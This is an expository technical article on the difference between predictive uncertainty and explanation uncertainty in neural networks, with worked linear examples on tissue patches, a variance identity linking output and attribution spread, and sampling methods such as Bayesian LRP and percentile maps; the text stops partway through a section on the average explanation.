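# Predictive uncertainty and explanation uncertainty in neural networks

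## Being unsure of an answer and being unsure of its reasons

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) uses an example in which software cuts a very large scanned image of a cancer patient's tissue slide into small patches, and a neural network classifies each patch as cancer or not cancer. Suppose the network classifies one patch as cancer. A doctor who has to act on that answer will want to know how sure the network is that the patch shows cancer. The doctor may also want to know how sure anyone can be that the crowded cells in one corner produced the answer, rather than the colour of the stain or a scratch on the glass.

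Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a model is of its output for a given input. Explanation uncertainty is how much the account of which input features, such as pixels, drove that output varies across equally plausible models or across repeated runs of the explanation method. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024) describes explanation uncertainty in terms of confidence in the importance that a method assigns to input features.

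High predictive uncertainty is a reason for the doctor to send the patch to a second reader. If the explanation is uncertain, the doctor has a reason not to rely on the highlighted cells to locate the tumour, even if the prediction of "cancer" has low uncertainty.

### What a classifier outputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. A classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. A gap of 0 gives each class 0.5, a gap of 2 gives the favoured class 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives it 0.98.

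In *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, a study of colonoscopy images, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2020) call it generally ill-advised to read a score of 0.98 as "98 per cent sure". Bykov and colleagues make the same objection about the scores for tissue patches.

Part of the trouble is extrapolation. Suppose the gap grows in proportion to how dark the cell nuclei are, and the darkest training patches had a darkness of 1 and a gap of 2. A patch from a badly overstained slide, with a darkness of 4, then gets a gap of 8 and a softmax score of 0.9997, the highest in the batch, even though it is unlike anything in the training data.

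The score also comes from a single set of weights. Another network, trained on the same slides and just as accurate overall, might give the same patch 0.3, and the first network's score of 0.98 would not show that disagreement. Engineers can calibrate a classifier so that about nine in ten of the patches it scores 0.9 really are cancer. This helps, but calibration holds only on average, over many patches that resemble the ones used to check it, so it does not guarantee that the score for a doctor's one patch is reliable.

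### Attributing an output to features

An attribution is a score that measures how much an input feature contributed to one output. Some papers call it "relevance" instead. An explanation method is a procedure that computes attributions. When the features are pixels, the scores form a heatmap that a viewer can lay over the image.

A linear model with two features is enough to show the idea. Let x₁ measure how crowded the nuclei in a patch are and x₂ how much healthy connective tissue it contains, and let the model's score for cancer be

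f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂

For a patch with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the score is 6 − 2 = 4. The gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature, is (3, −2) for every patch, so by itself it describes the model to the doctor but not this particular patch. The gradient times input method multiplies each rate by the feature's value, giving attributions of 6 for crowding and −2 for connective tissue.

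These attributions add up to 4, the model's score. This property is called completeness. It means that the attributions for an input add up to the output, or to the difference between that output and the output at some reference input. If the model also had a constant term of 1, the score would be 5, but the attributions would still add up to 4, the difference between 5 and the score of 1 at the reference (0, 0).

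The attributions depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is a typical patch with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, its score is 1, so there is a difference of 3 to explain, and the attributions become 3 and 0. Connective tissue counted against cancer before, but its attribution is now 0, though neither the model nor the patch being explained has changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the reference among five such choices and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

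Gradient times input can fail on real networks because they are not linear. Suppose an output rises with crowding until crowding reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At a crowding of 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives crowding no credit for an output that it alone produced. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplying by the distance between them. In this example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so crowding gets an attribution of 1, the whole output.

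Three other methods recur throughout the literature:

- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides a unit's score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so that the total stays the same. For networks without constant terms whose units pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero (ReLU networks), its basic rule reduces to gradient times input.
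- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of that model are the attributions.
- SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's attribution is the average change in output when the feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join. The user has to decide what the output is when a feature is "absent".

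On the linear model with a reference of zero, LRP, integrated gradients and SHAP all return 6 and −2. On trained networks, their results differ. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and others, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same network and the same patch yield somewhat different scores. Explanation-method error is variation that comes from a method's own sampling or settings while the network stays fixed. More LIME samples would reduce this error, but more training slides would not.

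### Where a distribution over networks comes from

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. Bayesian statistics describes this situation with a probability distribution over the weights given the training data, the posterior. Bayes' rule defines it:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D)

W stands for the weights and D for the training data. The prior p(W) describes how plausible each set of weights was before training, p(D | W) measures how well a given set of weights accounts for the labels, and p(D) is the average of p(D | W) over all possible weights, weighted by the prior. A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging the softmax outputs over all possible weights, weighted by the posterior p(W | D).

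Nobody can compute p(D) for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners approximate using a handful or a few hundred members. A member is one network, either drawn from the posterior or belonging to an ensemble.

The approximation that takes the least computation uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at every step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at test time, so each run uses a slightly different network. Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed the method, treat the runs as approximate draws from the posterior. The method needs no retraining and works on any network with a dropout layer.

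The Laplace method also starts from an already trained network. It places a Gaussian over the trained weights and sets the Gaussian's width from the curvature of the fit, so that it is narrow where a small change in the weights would make the fit much worse and wide where a change would hardly matter.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. This takes a lot of computation, since an ensemble of ten networks requires ten training runs. The networks are not strictly draws from the posterior, but they can reach quite different solutions to the task, whereas dropout and the Laplace method explore the area around one trained network.

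Both uncertainties can be measured from the members. The spread of the members' outputs for a patch reflects predictive uncertainty. Applying an explanation method to every member yields a set of attributions for the same patch, called the explanation distribution. The standard deviation of each feature's score across that set is one measure of explanation uncertainty.

### Dividing predictive uncertainty into parts

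A network's answer can be uncertain because the patch is blurred or because it shows a rare tumour that was missing from the training slides. The blur causes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains even with the right model. The rare tumour causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and could be reduced with more data. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks through Input Uncertainties* (2018) makes the same distinction.

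Entropy makes it possible to put numbers on the two. The entropy of a prediction is H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. With two classes it is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when the split is even. For a set of members the following identity holds:

entropy of the mean prediction = mean entropy of the members (aleatoric) + mutual information (epistemic)

Or, for M members with predictions p₁ to p_M:

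H( (1/M) Σ pₘ ) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The mutual information I is the average amount one would learn about the label by finding out which member is the right model. It is zero when all members give the same prediction, and it is never negative, because the entropy of an average of several distributions is at least as large as the average of their entropies. Three pairs of members illustrate the identity, with probabilities given for cancer and entropies in bits.

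| Member A | Member B | Mean prediction | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The last two rows have the same mean prediction and total uncertainty. When both members give 0.50, the patch itself looks ambiguous, and a sharper scan might help. When one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, each network's prediction is confident, but the training data did not determine which is right.

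This division can fail, though, when the members make the same mistake. Networks with the same architecture and training slides may all give the rare tumour a probability of 0.02, and the mutual information will then be close to zero when it ought to be large.

This identity contains no attributions, and explanation uncertainty can vary independently of every term in it. Suppose the linear models again have two features, x₁ for crowded nuclei and x₂ now for dark staining, which rose and fell together in all the training slides, so the data could not show which one matters. One member has learned f(x) = 4x₁ and another f(x) = 4x₂. For a patch with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, both give a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98, so the mutual information is zero. Yet gradient times input gives attributions of (4, 0) for the first member and (0, 4) for the second, which assigns the same score entirely to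 crowded nuclei in one and entirely to dark staining in the other.

A prediction can just as easily be uncertain while its explanation is stable. If both members have learned f(x) = 2x₁ − 2x₂, the same patch gets a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5, the most uncertain prediction possible with two classes. The attributions are (2, −2) for both members, so the explanation is perfectly stable, and it shows that the evidence from the two features cancels out.

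An explanation can be stable without describing a good reason. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe a study by Zech and others in which a network for diagnosing disease from x-rays had learned to use metal tokens that appeared in the images. Its precision dropped considerably on images without the tokens. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it is a shortcut. Relying on one is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's cues. If every member of an ensemble relies on the tokens, explanation uncertainty is low even though the tokens are not a valid reason for the diagnosis.

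An uncertainty attribution is a separate quantity that scores how much each input feature contributes to the predictive uncertainty, rather than to the prediction. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks through Input Uncertainties* motivates it by pointing out that a feature can affect the prediction a lot and the uncertainty very little, or vice versa. A smudge on the slide may get a high uncertainty attribution even when all members assign it the same score, so that the score itself has no uncertainty.

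### How explanation uncertainty became a subject of its own

Much of the early demand came from medicine. Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, cite a 2019 study by Tonekaboni and others of what clinicians want from machine learning. That study found two things crucial for a trustworthy support system: knowing the subset of features behind an outcome and having a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. Clinicians were thus asking for attributions and predictive uncertainty, but not for uncertainty about the attributions.

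Early technical work also treated explanation and predictive uncertainty as separate questions, side by side. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks through Input Uncertainties* (2018) examined which input features contributed to a decision and how confident the model was in it. *Uncertainty and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) applied both kinds of tool to images of colorectal polyps, growths in the bowel that can precede cancer. It paired estimates of uncertainty in the prediction with maps of the important pixels, but did not yet estimate how uncertain the maps were.

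Wickstrøm and colleagues did ask that question in the extended version of their work, which later papers do not always give enough credit. Physicians miss between 8 and 37 per cent of polyps during screening, depending on size and type, and the team wanted software that could outline polyps and make its limits clear. They trained three network architectures to label every pixel as polyp or colon, using 912 colonoscopy images from 36 patients, with no patient in both the training and test sets. The best of the three reached a mean overlap with the physicians' outlines of 0.767, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.587 on polyps.

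In a study of polyp images, researchers estimated predictive uncertainty by running each image through a network many times with Monte Carlo dropout and taking the standard deviation of the softmax output at each pixel. Wrong predictions were significantly more uncertain than correct ones. For attributions, they used guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the output with respect to each input pixel and sets negative gradients to zero at every layer during the backward pass. The resulting maps suggested that the networks relied on the shape and edges of polyps.

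They argued that a map from one backward pass has the same weakness as a prediction from one forward pass, in that neither indicates how far to trust it. Their new step was to repeat the forward and backward passes with dropout switched on and take the standard deviation of the gradient at each input pixel, which they called Monte Carlo Guided Backpropagation. In present terms, the method draws members from an approximate posterior, explains each one, and measures the spread of the explanation distribution. Its weakness is its use of guided backpropagation, which does not satisfy completeness and whose spread in gradients has no fixed relation to a spread in the output.

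Two papers from 2020 focused on explanation uncertainty. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues repeatedly sampled a network's weights and produced an explanation for each set. Wickstrøm and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks on clinical time series and compared the networks' attributions.

In a preprint dated 17 June 2020, Bykov and colleagues wrote that no methods for quantifying the uncertainties of explanations had been conceived so far, and that they knew of no prior work on the matter for neural networks. This was wrong as stated, because Schwab and Karlen had already put uncertainty estimates on feature importance in *CXPlain*, in October 2019. Their method trains a second model to predict how much each input contributes to the output of the first. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), they train many such explanation models, each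 on examples drawn with replacement from the training set, and use the disagreement between them to compute a confidence interval for each feature. Schwab and Karlen found that the uncertainty estimates correlated strongly with how accurate the importance scores were on unseen data. *RELAX* (2021), a paper on explaining learned representations, cites another predecessor, a 2019 workshop paper by Zhang and others on uncertainty in LIME explanations.

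One could defend the claim against CXPlain, because CXPlain's intervals capture the error of the explanation method for a fixed network, while Bykov and colleagues wanted to capture the variation that comes from not knowing the right network. That defence does not work against the polyp study, which samples the weights and had been online since 20 November 2019, almost seven months before *How Much Can I Trust You?*. The later paper is more general, though. Its framework accepts any explanation method and any approximation of the posterior, and it uses percentiles of the explanation distribution, where the polyp study used only a standard deviation.

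Later claims of novelty were narrower. Bykov and colleagues describe their 2021 method as the first practical one for explaining Bayesian neural networks. Even that is debatable, because the polyp study introduces its dropout networks as an approximation to a Bayesian neural network and then explains them. Wickstrøm and colleagues claim that nobody had previously used a deep ensemble to estimate uncertainty in explanations in clinical tasks, and they name the polyp study as an exception to the general neglect of the subject. None of the earlier work described here contradicts their claim. CXPlain uses an ensemble of explanation models, not of the networks that make the predictions.

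## How the two uncertainties are connected mathematically

Both uncertainties come from the same collection of networks. An answer can be certain while its explanation is uncertain, and an explanation can be certain while the answer is uncertain, but the second case is impossible if the attributions add up to the output. Networks that give different outputs must then also have different attributions, although networks with different attributions can still give the same output.

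### One distribution over networks

Let f(x; W) be the output of a network with weights W for an input x. With two classes it is convenient to take f as the gap between the logits for cancer and for not cancer, so that the probability of cancer is 1 / (1 + e^−f). Let R(x; W) be the attribution vector, which has one score Rᵢ for each of the d input features. Bykov and colleagues point out that R is a deterministic function of the input for any given W. (This assumes an explanation method without random sampling, which excludes LIME.) Drawing a W from the posterior p(W | D) therefore yields an output and an explanation together, and each has its own distribution:

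predictive distribution: p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | f(x; W)) p(W | D) dW

explanation distribution: p(R | x, D) = ∫ δ(R − R(x; W)) p(W | D) dW

The δ assigns all of a network's probability to that network's explanation. Bykov and colleagues write R(x; W) instead of the δ. Strictly, their integral gives the average explanation rather than the distribution, but their method samples from the distribution as intended. When M ensemble members replace the full posterior, both integrals become averages over the members.

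Explanation uncertainty is the spread of R. Predictive uncertainty has an aleatoric part, which rises when f is near 0, and an epistemic part, which comes from differences in f between ensemble members. Only these differences are necessarily connected to the spread of R.

### Four pairs of networks

The table shows four pairs of linear networks applied to a patch with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, where x₁ again stands for crowded nuclei and x₂ for dark staining. Attributions are gradient times input, computed on the logit gap f, and entropies are in bits.

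| Case | Member 1 | Member 2 | Probabilities of cancer | Attributions | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 3x₁ | 3x₁ | 0.953 and 0.953 | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| (b) | 3x₁ | 3x₂ | 0.953 and 0.953 | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| (c) | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, −2) and (2, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (d) | 2x₁ | −2x₁ | 0.881 and 0.119 | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

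In case (a), both networks give the same answer with fairly high confidence and for the same reason. Case (b) repeats the earlier example, in which two networks give the same answer for different reasons, but with slightly smaller weights. Its probabilities and all three entropies match those of (a), so any measure of predictive uncertainty for this patch has the same value for both pairs, even though their attributions differ.

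Cases (c) and (d) both have an average probability of 0.5 and a total entropy of 1 bit. In (c), each network has two known pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions. In (d), both networks base their predictions on crowding, but one treats it as a sign of cancer and the other as a sign of health. More training slides could resolve the disagreement in (d), but they would not help with (c) if both networks have learned the two features correctly.

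Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and their interpretation of its scores suits case (c). They treat f = 0 as maximal uncertainty, a positive score as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it. Scores of (2, −2) then mean that the patch contains evidence on both sides. A patch with no evidence would also get a probability of 0.5, but its scores would be (0, 0).

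That distinction depends on the explanation method, even among methods that satisfy completeness. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides the output among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each one's contribution. The scores add up to the output, but they all have the same sign as the output. In case (c) the output is 0, so both features would score 0 and the explanation would not show the conflict.

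Averaging the explanations also loses information about how the members differ, which is visible only in the spread. Bykov and colleagues prove that for gradients, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule on ReLU networks, the average of the members' explanations equals the explanation of their average output. In case (b) the average is (1.5, 1.5), which correctly explains a network computing 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, but neither member computes that function. In case (d) the average is (0, 0), the same as for two networks that ignore the patch.

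### The variance identity

Suppose the attributions of every member add up to its output, so that f = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d. Write a bar for the average over members. Then each member's deviation from the average output is the sum of the deviations of its attributions:

f − f̄ = (R₁ − R̄₁) + (R₂ − R̄₂) + … + (R_d − R̄_d)

Squaring both sides gives the square of each term on the right, plus the products of every pair of different terms. Averaging over the members turns the squares into variances and the products into covariances:

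Var(f) = Σᵢ Var(Rᵢ) + Σ(i≠j) Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

This identity follows from the rule for the variance of a sum and needs no theory of neural networks. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) prove the same identity for ensembles and use the covariances to find which inputs make a network's predictions uncertain.

In case (b) the score for crowding is 3 in one network and 0 in the other. Its average is 1.5 and its variance is 1.5² = 2.25. Staining has the same variance. Whenever one score is 1.5 above its average the other is 1.5 below, so the covariance is −2.25, and it enters the sum twice:

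Var(f) = 2.25 + 2.25 − 4.5 = 0

The disagreement about crowding exactly cancels the disagreement about staining. In case (d), crowding has a variance of 4 and staining has a variance of 0, so their covariance is 0 and Var(f) = 4. In cases (a) and (c), every term is zero.

Rearranging the same algebra shows how much of the explanation uncertainty the output forces. Give each feature an equal share of the output, f/d, and look at how its actual score differs from that share. These differences add up to zero for every member, which leads to

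Σᵢ Var(Rᵢ) = Var(f) / d + Σᵢ Var(Rᵢ − f/d)

The left side is the total variance of the attributions. On the right, Var(f) / d is the smallest total variance that disagreement about the output can cause, and the remaining sum is variation that cancels out when the attributions are added up. The three quantities are 4.5, 0 and 4.5 in case (b), and 4, 2 and 2 in case (d).

A sum of variances cannot be negative, so

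Var(f) ≤ d × Σᵢ Var(Rᵢ)

If the members' outputs differ, at least one feature's attribution must differ too. With two classes, the members' probabilities are equal exactly when their logit gaps are equal, so some attribution must also vary whenever mutual information, the epistemic uncertainty in bits, is above zero. Therefore, if complete attributions are identical across all members, any remaining predictive uncertainty is aleatoric, as in case (c).

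*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) uses experiments with LIME to argue for a similar connection. In its examples, each prediction comes from a randomly chosen member of an ensemble, and the paper treats the model's predictive uncertainty as an extra source of variability in the explanation. For complete attributions, this extra variability is at least Var(f) / d.

No inequality holds in the opposite direction. Let one network compute 13x₁ − 10x₂ and another −10x₁ + 13x₂. Both give the patch a logit gap of 3 and a probability of 0.953, as in case (b). But the attributions are (13, −10) and (−10, 13), and the variance of each feature's score has risen from 2.25 to 132.25. Larger weights that still sum to 3 would raise the variance further without changing the prediction for this patch, though the networks would disagree on a patch that was crowded but pale.

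Random error in the explanation method can produce the same pattern with only one network. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, estimates the scores from a random selection of altered inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe how it imposes completeness as a hard constraint. Repeated runs on a fixed network can therefore give different scores for individual features, but the errors cancel out in the sum, so the total is always the same. None of this variation reflects doubt about the answer.

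### How much the guarantee is worth

The inequality guarantees some spread in the attributions, but the spread may be too small to notice. A 224 by 224 image has d = 50,176 if each pixel counts as one feature. Suppose the members disagree seriously, with logit gaps that have a standard deviation of 2, as in case (d). The inequality then guarantees only that some pixel's score has a standard deviation of at least 2/50,176, or about 0.00004. If the disagreement is divided evenly among the pixels, every pixel's score will look stable.

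Grouping the pixels helps. If software divides the image into 20 regions and adds the pixel scores in each, the regional scores still sum to the output, so the identity applies with d = 20. At least one regional score must then have a standard deviation of 0.1 or more.

The variance of f is also an imperfect guide to how much the members disagree in practice. Logit gaps of 2 and −2 have a variance of 4 and give 0.47 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Gaps of 6 and 10 have the same variance, but the probabilities are 0.9975 and 0.99995, and the epistemic uncertainty is only about 0.001 bits. The inequality still requires the attributions to vary just as much in total, even though the difference in probability would not matter to anyone acting on the prediction.

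Treating the variances alone as a breakdown of predictive uncertainty can also mislead. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) note that the variance of explanations usually measures uncertainty in the explanation, but can also serve as an uncertainty attribution under certain constraints, naming linearity and conservation (another word for completeness). They take each feature's variance as its uncertainty attribution and leave out the covariances. Case (b) meets both constraints, yet its features would get uncertainty attributions of 2.25 each, 4.5 in total, for an output with zero variance. The attributions add up to the output variance only if the covariances sum to zero.

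### Constant terms and reference outputs

All of this depends on attributions that add up to the output, a property called completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that gradient times input is complete for any ReLU network without biases, the constant terms added at each unit. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so near any input the network behaves like a linear function with no constant. Sarpong and Commey are therefore too strict when they list gradient times input as complete only for linear models.

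When a network has biases, the gradient-times-input scores no longer sum to the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the remainder is a second sum, in which each bias is multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) restates this result for each class separately and reports a numerical check in which the two sides of the equation agreed to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Some biases are implicit and easy to overlook, such as those from batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages stored during training. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

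The guarantee no longer holds if the bias differs between members. Suppose one network computes the logit gap as 3x₁ and another as 3x₁ − 6. For the patch, the gaps are 3 and −3, so the networks give cancer probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047. Gradient times input returns (3, 0) for both, so the explanations are identical even though the predictions are opposite.

Write B for the part of the output that the attributions leave out, so that f = Σᵢ Rᵢ + B. The identity becomes

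Var(f) = Var(Σᵢ Rᵢ) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(Σᵢ Rᵢ, B)

The guarantee still holds if B is the same in every member. Otherwise, one can restore it by treating B as an additional feature with its own score. Bach and colleagues use a linear model to illustrate another option, which is to divide the bias equally among the inputs. For the two networks above, this gives (3, 0) and (0, −3), which add up to the outputs and make the disagreement visible. But part of the disagreement now appears under staining, which neither network uses, so a separate score for the bias describes the networks more accurately.

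With integrated gradients, B is the output at the reference input. An all-black reference patch resembles nothing in the training slides, so the members may give it different outputs. Each member's attributions then explain only the difference between its output and its own B, and part of the predictive uncertainty comes from differences in B. Anyone using integrated gradients this way should report how much the members disagree about the reference.

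The choice of reference can also make attributions differ between networks with identical outputs. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two such networks for handwritten digits, one that expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and one that expects them from −1 to 0. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a reference of zero give the two networks different attributions. For example, the pixel in the function 3x₁ scores 3 when x₁ = 1. On the shifted scale, the same pixel has the value 0 and the function becomes 3x₁ + 3, so the pixel scores 0 and the constant supplies the whole output. Integrated gradients give both networks the same attributions if the reference is a black image, which is 0 on the first scale and −1 on the second.

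### LRP rules that lose relevance

LRP's governing principle, according to Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, is conservation of the total, which should protect it from this problem, but not every rule in use conserves the total. The common epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator when dividing up a unit's relevance, to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. If the contributions add up to 3 and ε is 0.1, the inputs receive 3/3.1 of the relevance, about 97 per cent, and the rest is lost. Units with weaker activity lose a larger share, so the total loss can differ from member to member. Anders and colleagues note that software packages often provide only the epsilon rule or the simplest LRP rule.

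Many LRP rules also count the bias as an input in the denominator, so the relevance assigned to the bias does not reach the pixels. The gamma rule that Bley and colleagues use in their experiments does this. Their proof of the identity assumes that attributions add up to the output, so it applies only approximately to those experiments when the networks have biases.

*Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* instead starts LRP with a relevance of 1 at the output of the predicted class, whatever the network's score. This makes sense for comparing which inputs matter across many recordings, but it removes the link between the predicted probability and the size of the attributions. Networks computing x₁ and 5x₁ give the patch probabilities of 0.731 and 0.993, but both would get the attributions (1, 0).

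### Logits or probabilities

The guarantee also requires the attributions to add up to the same quantity whose variance measures predictive uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues measure a classifier's predictive uncertainty by the variance of the predicted class's softmax probability, so the attributions must add up to that probability. Attributions that add up to the logit break down the variance of the logit instead.

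Gradient times input scores do not add up to the probability even in a linear model without biases, because the softmax curve flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 1. For example, networks computing x₁ and 2.21x₁ give the patch probabilities of 0.731 and 0.901, but applying gradient times input to those probabilities gives crowding a score of 0.197 in both networks. The predictions differ but the scores match because the second network's larger weight offsets the flatter slope of its part of the curve. Integrated gradients avoid this problem if the members give the same output for the reference, because the scores add up to the change from that output to the one being explained.

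Explaining one class's logit on its own causes the opposite problem, because networks with identical predictions can appear to disagree. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that this amount can be any function of the input, and that adding it can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities or the training loss. Suppose one network has a cancer logit of 3x₁ and a healthy logit of 0, while another has logits of 3x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. They give identical probabilities for every patch, but explaining the cancer logit alone yields (3, 0) for the first and (3, 5) for the second. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the cancer logits are 3 and 8, so both measures would indicate disagreement.

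The effect is easy to produce in a real image classifier. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a network so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of its last pooling layer. The output probabilities do not change, but the heatmap changes radically when it is made with Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same weakness in related heatmaps that use the weights of the final layer. Separately trained ensemble members could differ this way without tampering, since the loss does not determine the amount shared by all the logits unless training also penalises large weights.

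Explaining the gap between two logits removes the amount they share, which is why f is the gap in the four cases above. With more than two classes, one can explain the gap between the two leading candidates. Published results do not always specify which output they explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attribution methods generally do not clearly distinguish between logits and probabilities, and that in its own tests the results of gradient-based methods varied considerably between the two.

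### Rescaled heatmaps

Software often processes the scores before displaying them. For their heatmaps, Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute value of each score and rescale the results to between 0 and 1, which gives good contrast. Applying these steps to every member's scores before measuring the spread can remove much of the disagreement between members.

In case (d) the attributions are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Taking absolute values and rescaling turns both into (1, 0). Crowding has all of the absolute attribution in both networks, so its share does not vary, even though it counts as evidence for cancer in one network and against it in the other. Dividing the signed scores by their total also gives (1, 0) for both networks, because the second network's negative score is divided by a negative total. The original scores for crowding have a standard deviation of 2, the same as the logit gap.

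## Measuring explanation uncertainty by sampling a network's weights

The direct way to measure explanation uncertainty is to draw weights from the posterior and explain the same input once for each draw. Bykov and colleagues proposed this for LRP in 2020 under the name Bayesian LRP. They extended it in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, which came out as a preprint in 2021 and, with more cautious claims, in a journal in September 2025. The procedure has four steps:

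1. Approximate the posterior with Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace method or a deep ensemble.
2. Draw N sets of weights, usually 100.
3. Run each of the N networks on the same input and apply the same explanation method to its output for the same class.
4. For each feature separately, collect the N scores and summarise them.

For a tissue patch of 224 by 224 pixels, the third step produces 100 heatmaps, and the fourth processes 50,176 lists of 100 numbers, one per pixel. The procedure is not specific to images or to LRP. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues applied both LRP and SHAP to a Bayesian network that classifies regimes of ocean dynamics, and compared the two sets of explanations with the predictions of physical theory.

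### Percentile maps

A percentile map assigns each feature a chosen percentile of its own scores across the draws. With 100 draws, the 5th percentile is the fifth-smallest score. Bykov and colleagues call the map of 5th percentiles the Intersection, because a pixel with a positive value there has a positive score in at least 95 per cent of the draws. They call the map of 95th percentiles the Union. A pixel can have a high value in the Union even if its score is high in only about one draw in twenty.

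In a 2020 example, VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labelled a photograph "castle". Ordinary LRP gave positive scores to the castle but also to a gas lamppost and a car. Bykov and colleagues then switched dropout on and sampled networks. The lamppost's score was negative at the 5th percentile and positive at the 95th, so the sign of its contribution depended on the network drawn. The castle's scores were still positive at the 5th percentile. The lamppost result is useful but fairly coarse, because a score that changes sign within this range could be positive in as few as 6 per cent of the draws or as many as 94 per cent.

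Low percentiles are cautious only about evidence for a class. A pixel becomes negative in the Intersection as soon as 5 per cent of the draws give it a negative score, so for evidence against the class, the Intersection is the permissive map and the Union is the strict one. The 2020 paper gets this wrong for a slide of lung tissue. The 5th percentile map showed cancerous areas in red (positive) and non-cancerous areas in blue (negative), and the paper describes both as captured with high certainty. This is correct for the red areas, but the blue areas shrank and turned red by the 95th percentile, so their negative scores were uncertain.

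A third map, UAI+, ignores negative scores and counts draws instead of ranking them. It divides every score by R_max, the largest score anywhere in the N heatmaps, and records how often the result exceeds a small threshold ε:

UAI+ᵢ(x) = (number of draws in which Rᵢ / R_max > ε) / N

Bykov and colleagues set ε to 0.05, roughly the level at which a positive score becomes visible in a heatmap. Their printed definition uses "less than" ε, which would give irrelevant pixels the highest values, but their figures show the opposite. *Bayes-PD* (2026) applies the method to a network that predicts binding from amino-acid sequences. It defines the measure as the share of 100 draws above the threshold, and takes absolute values first, so evidence against binding also counts.

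Dividing all the heatmaps by the same number preserves differences in the size of scores between draws, which rescaling each heatmap separately would remove. But it also makes UAI+ sensitive to outliers. If one draw gives one pixel a score of 100 and no other score exceeds 4, every other pixel falls below the threshold and gets a UAI+ of 0.

### The average explanation

The simplest summary is the mean of the N heatmaps. As the previous section noted, it can also be the exact explanation of the networks' mean output. Write T for the explanation method and E for the average over draws:

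T(E[f]) = E[T(f)]

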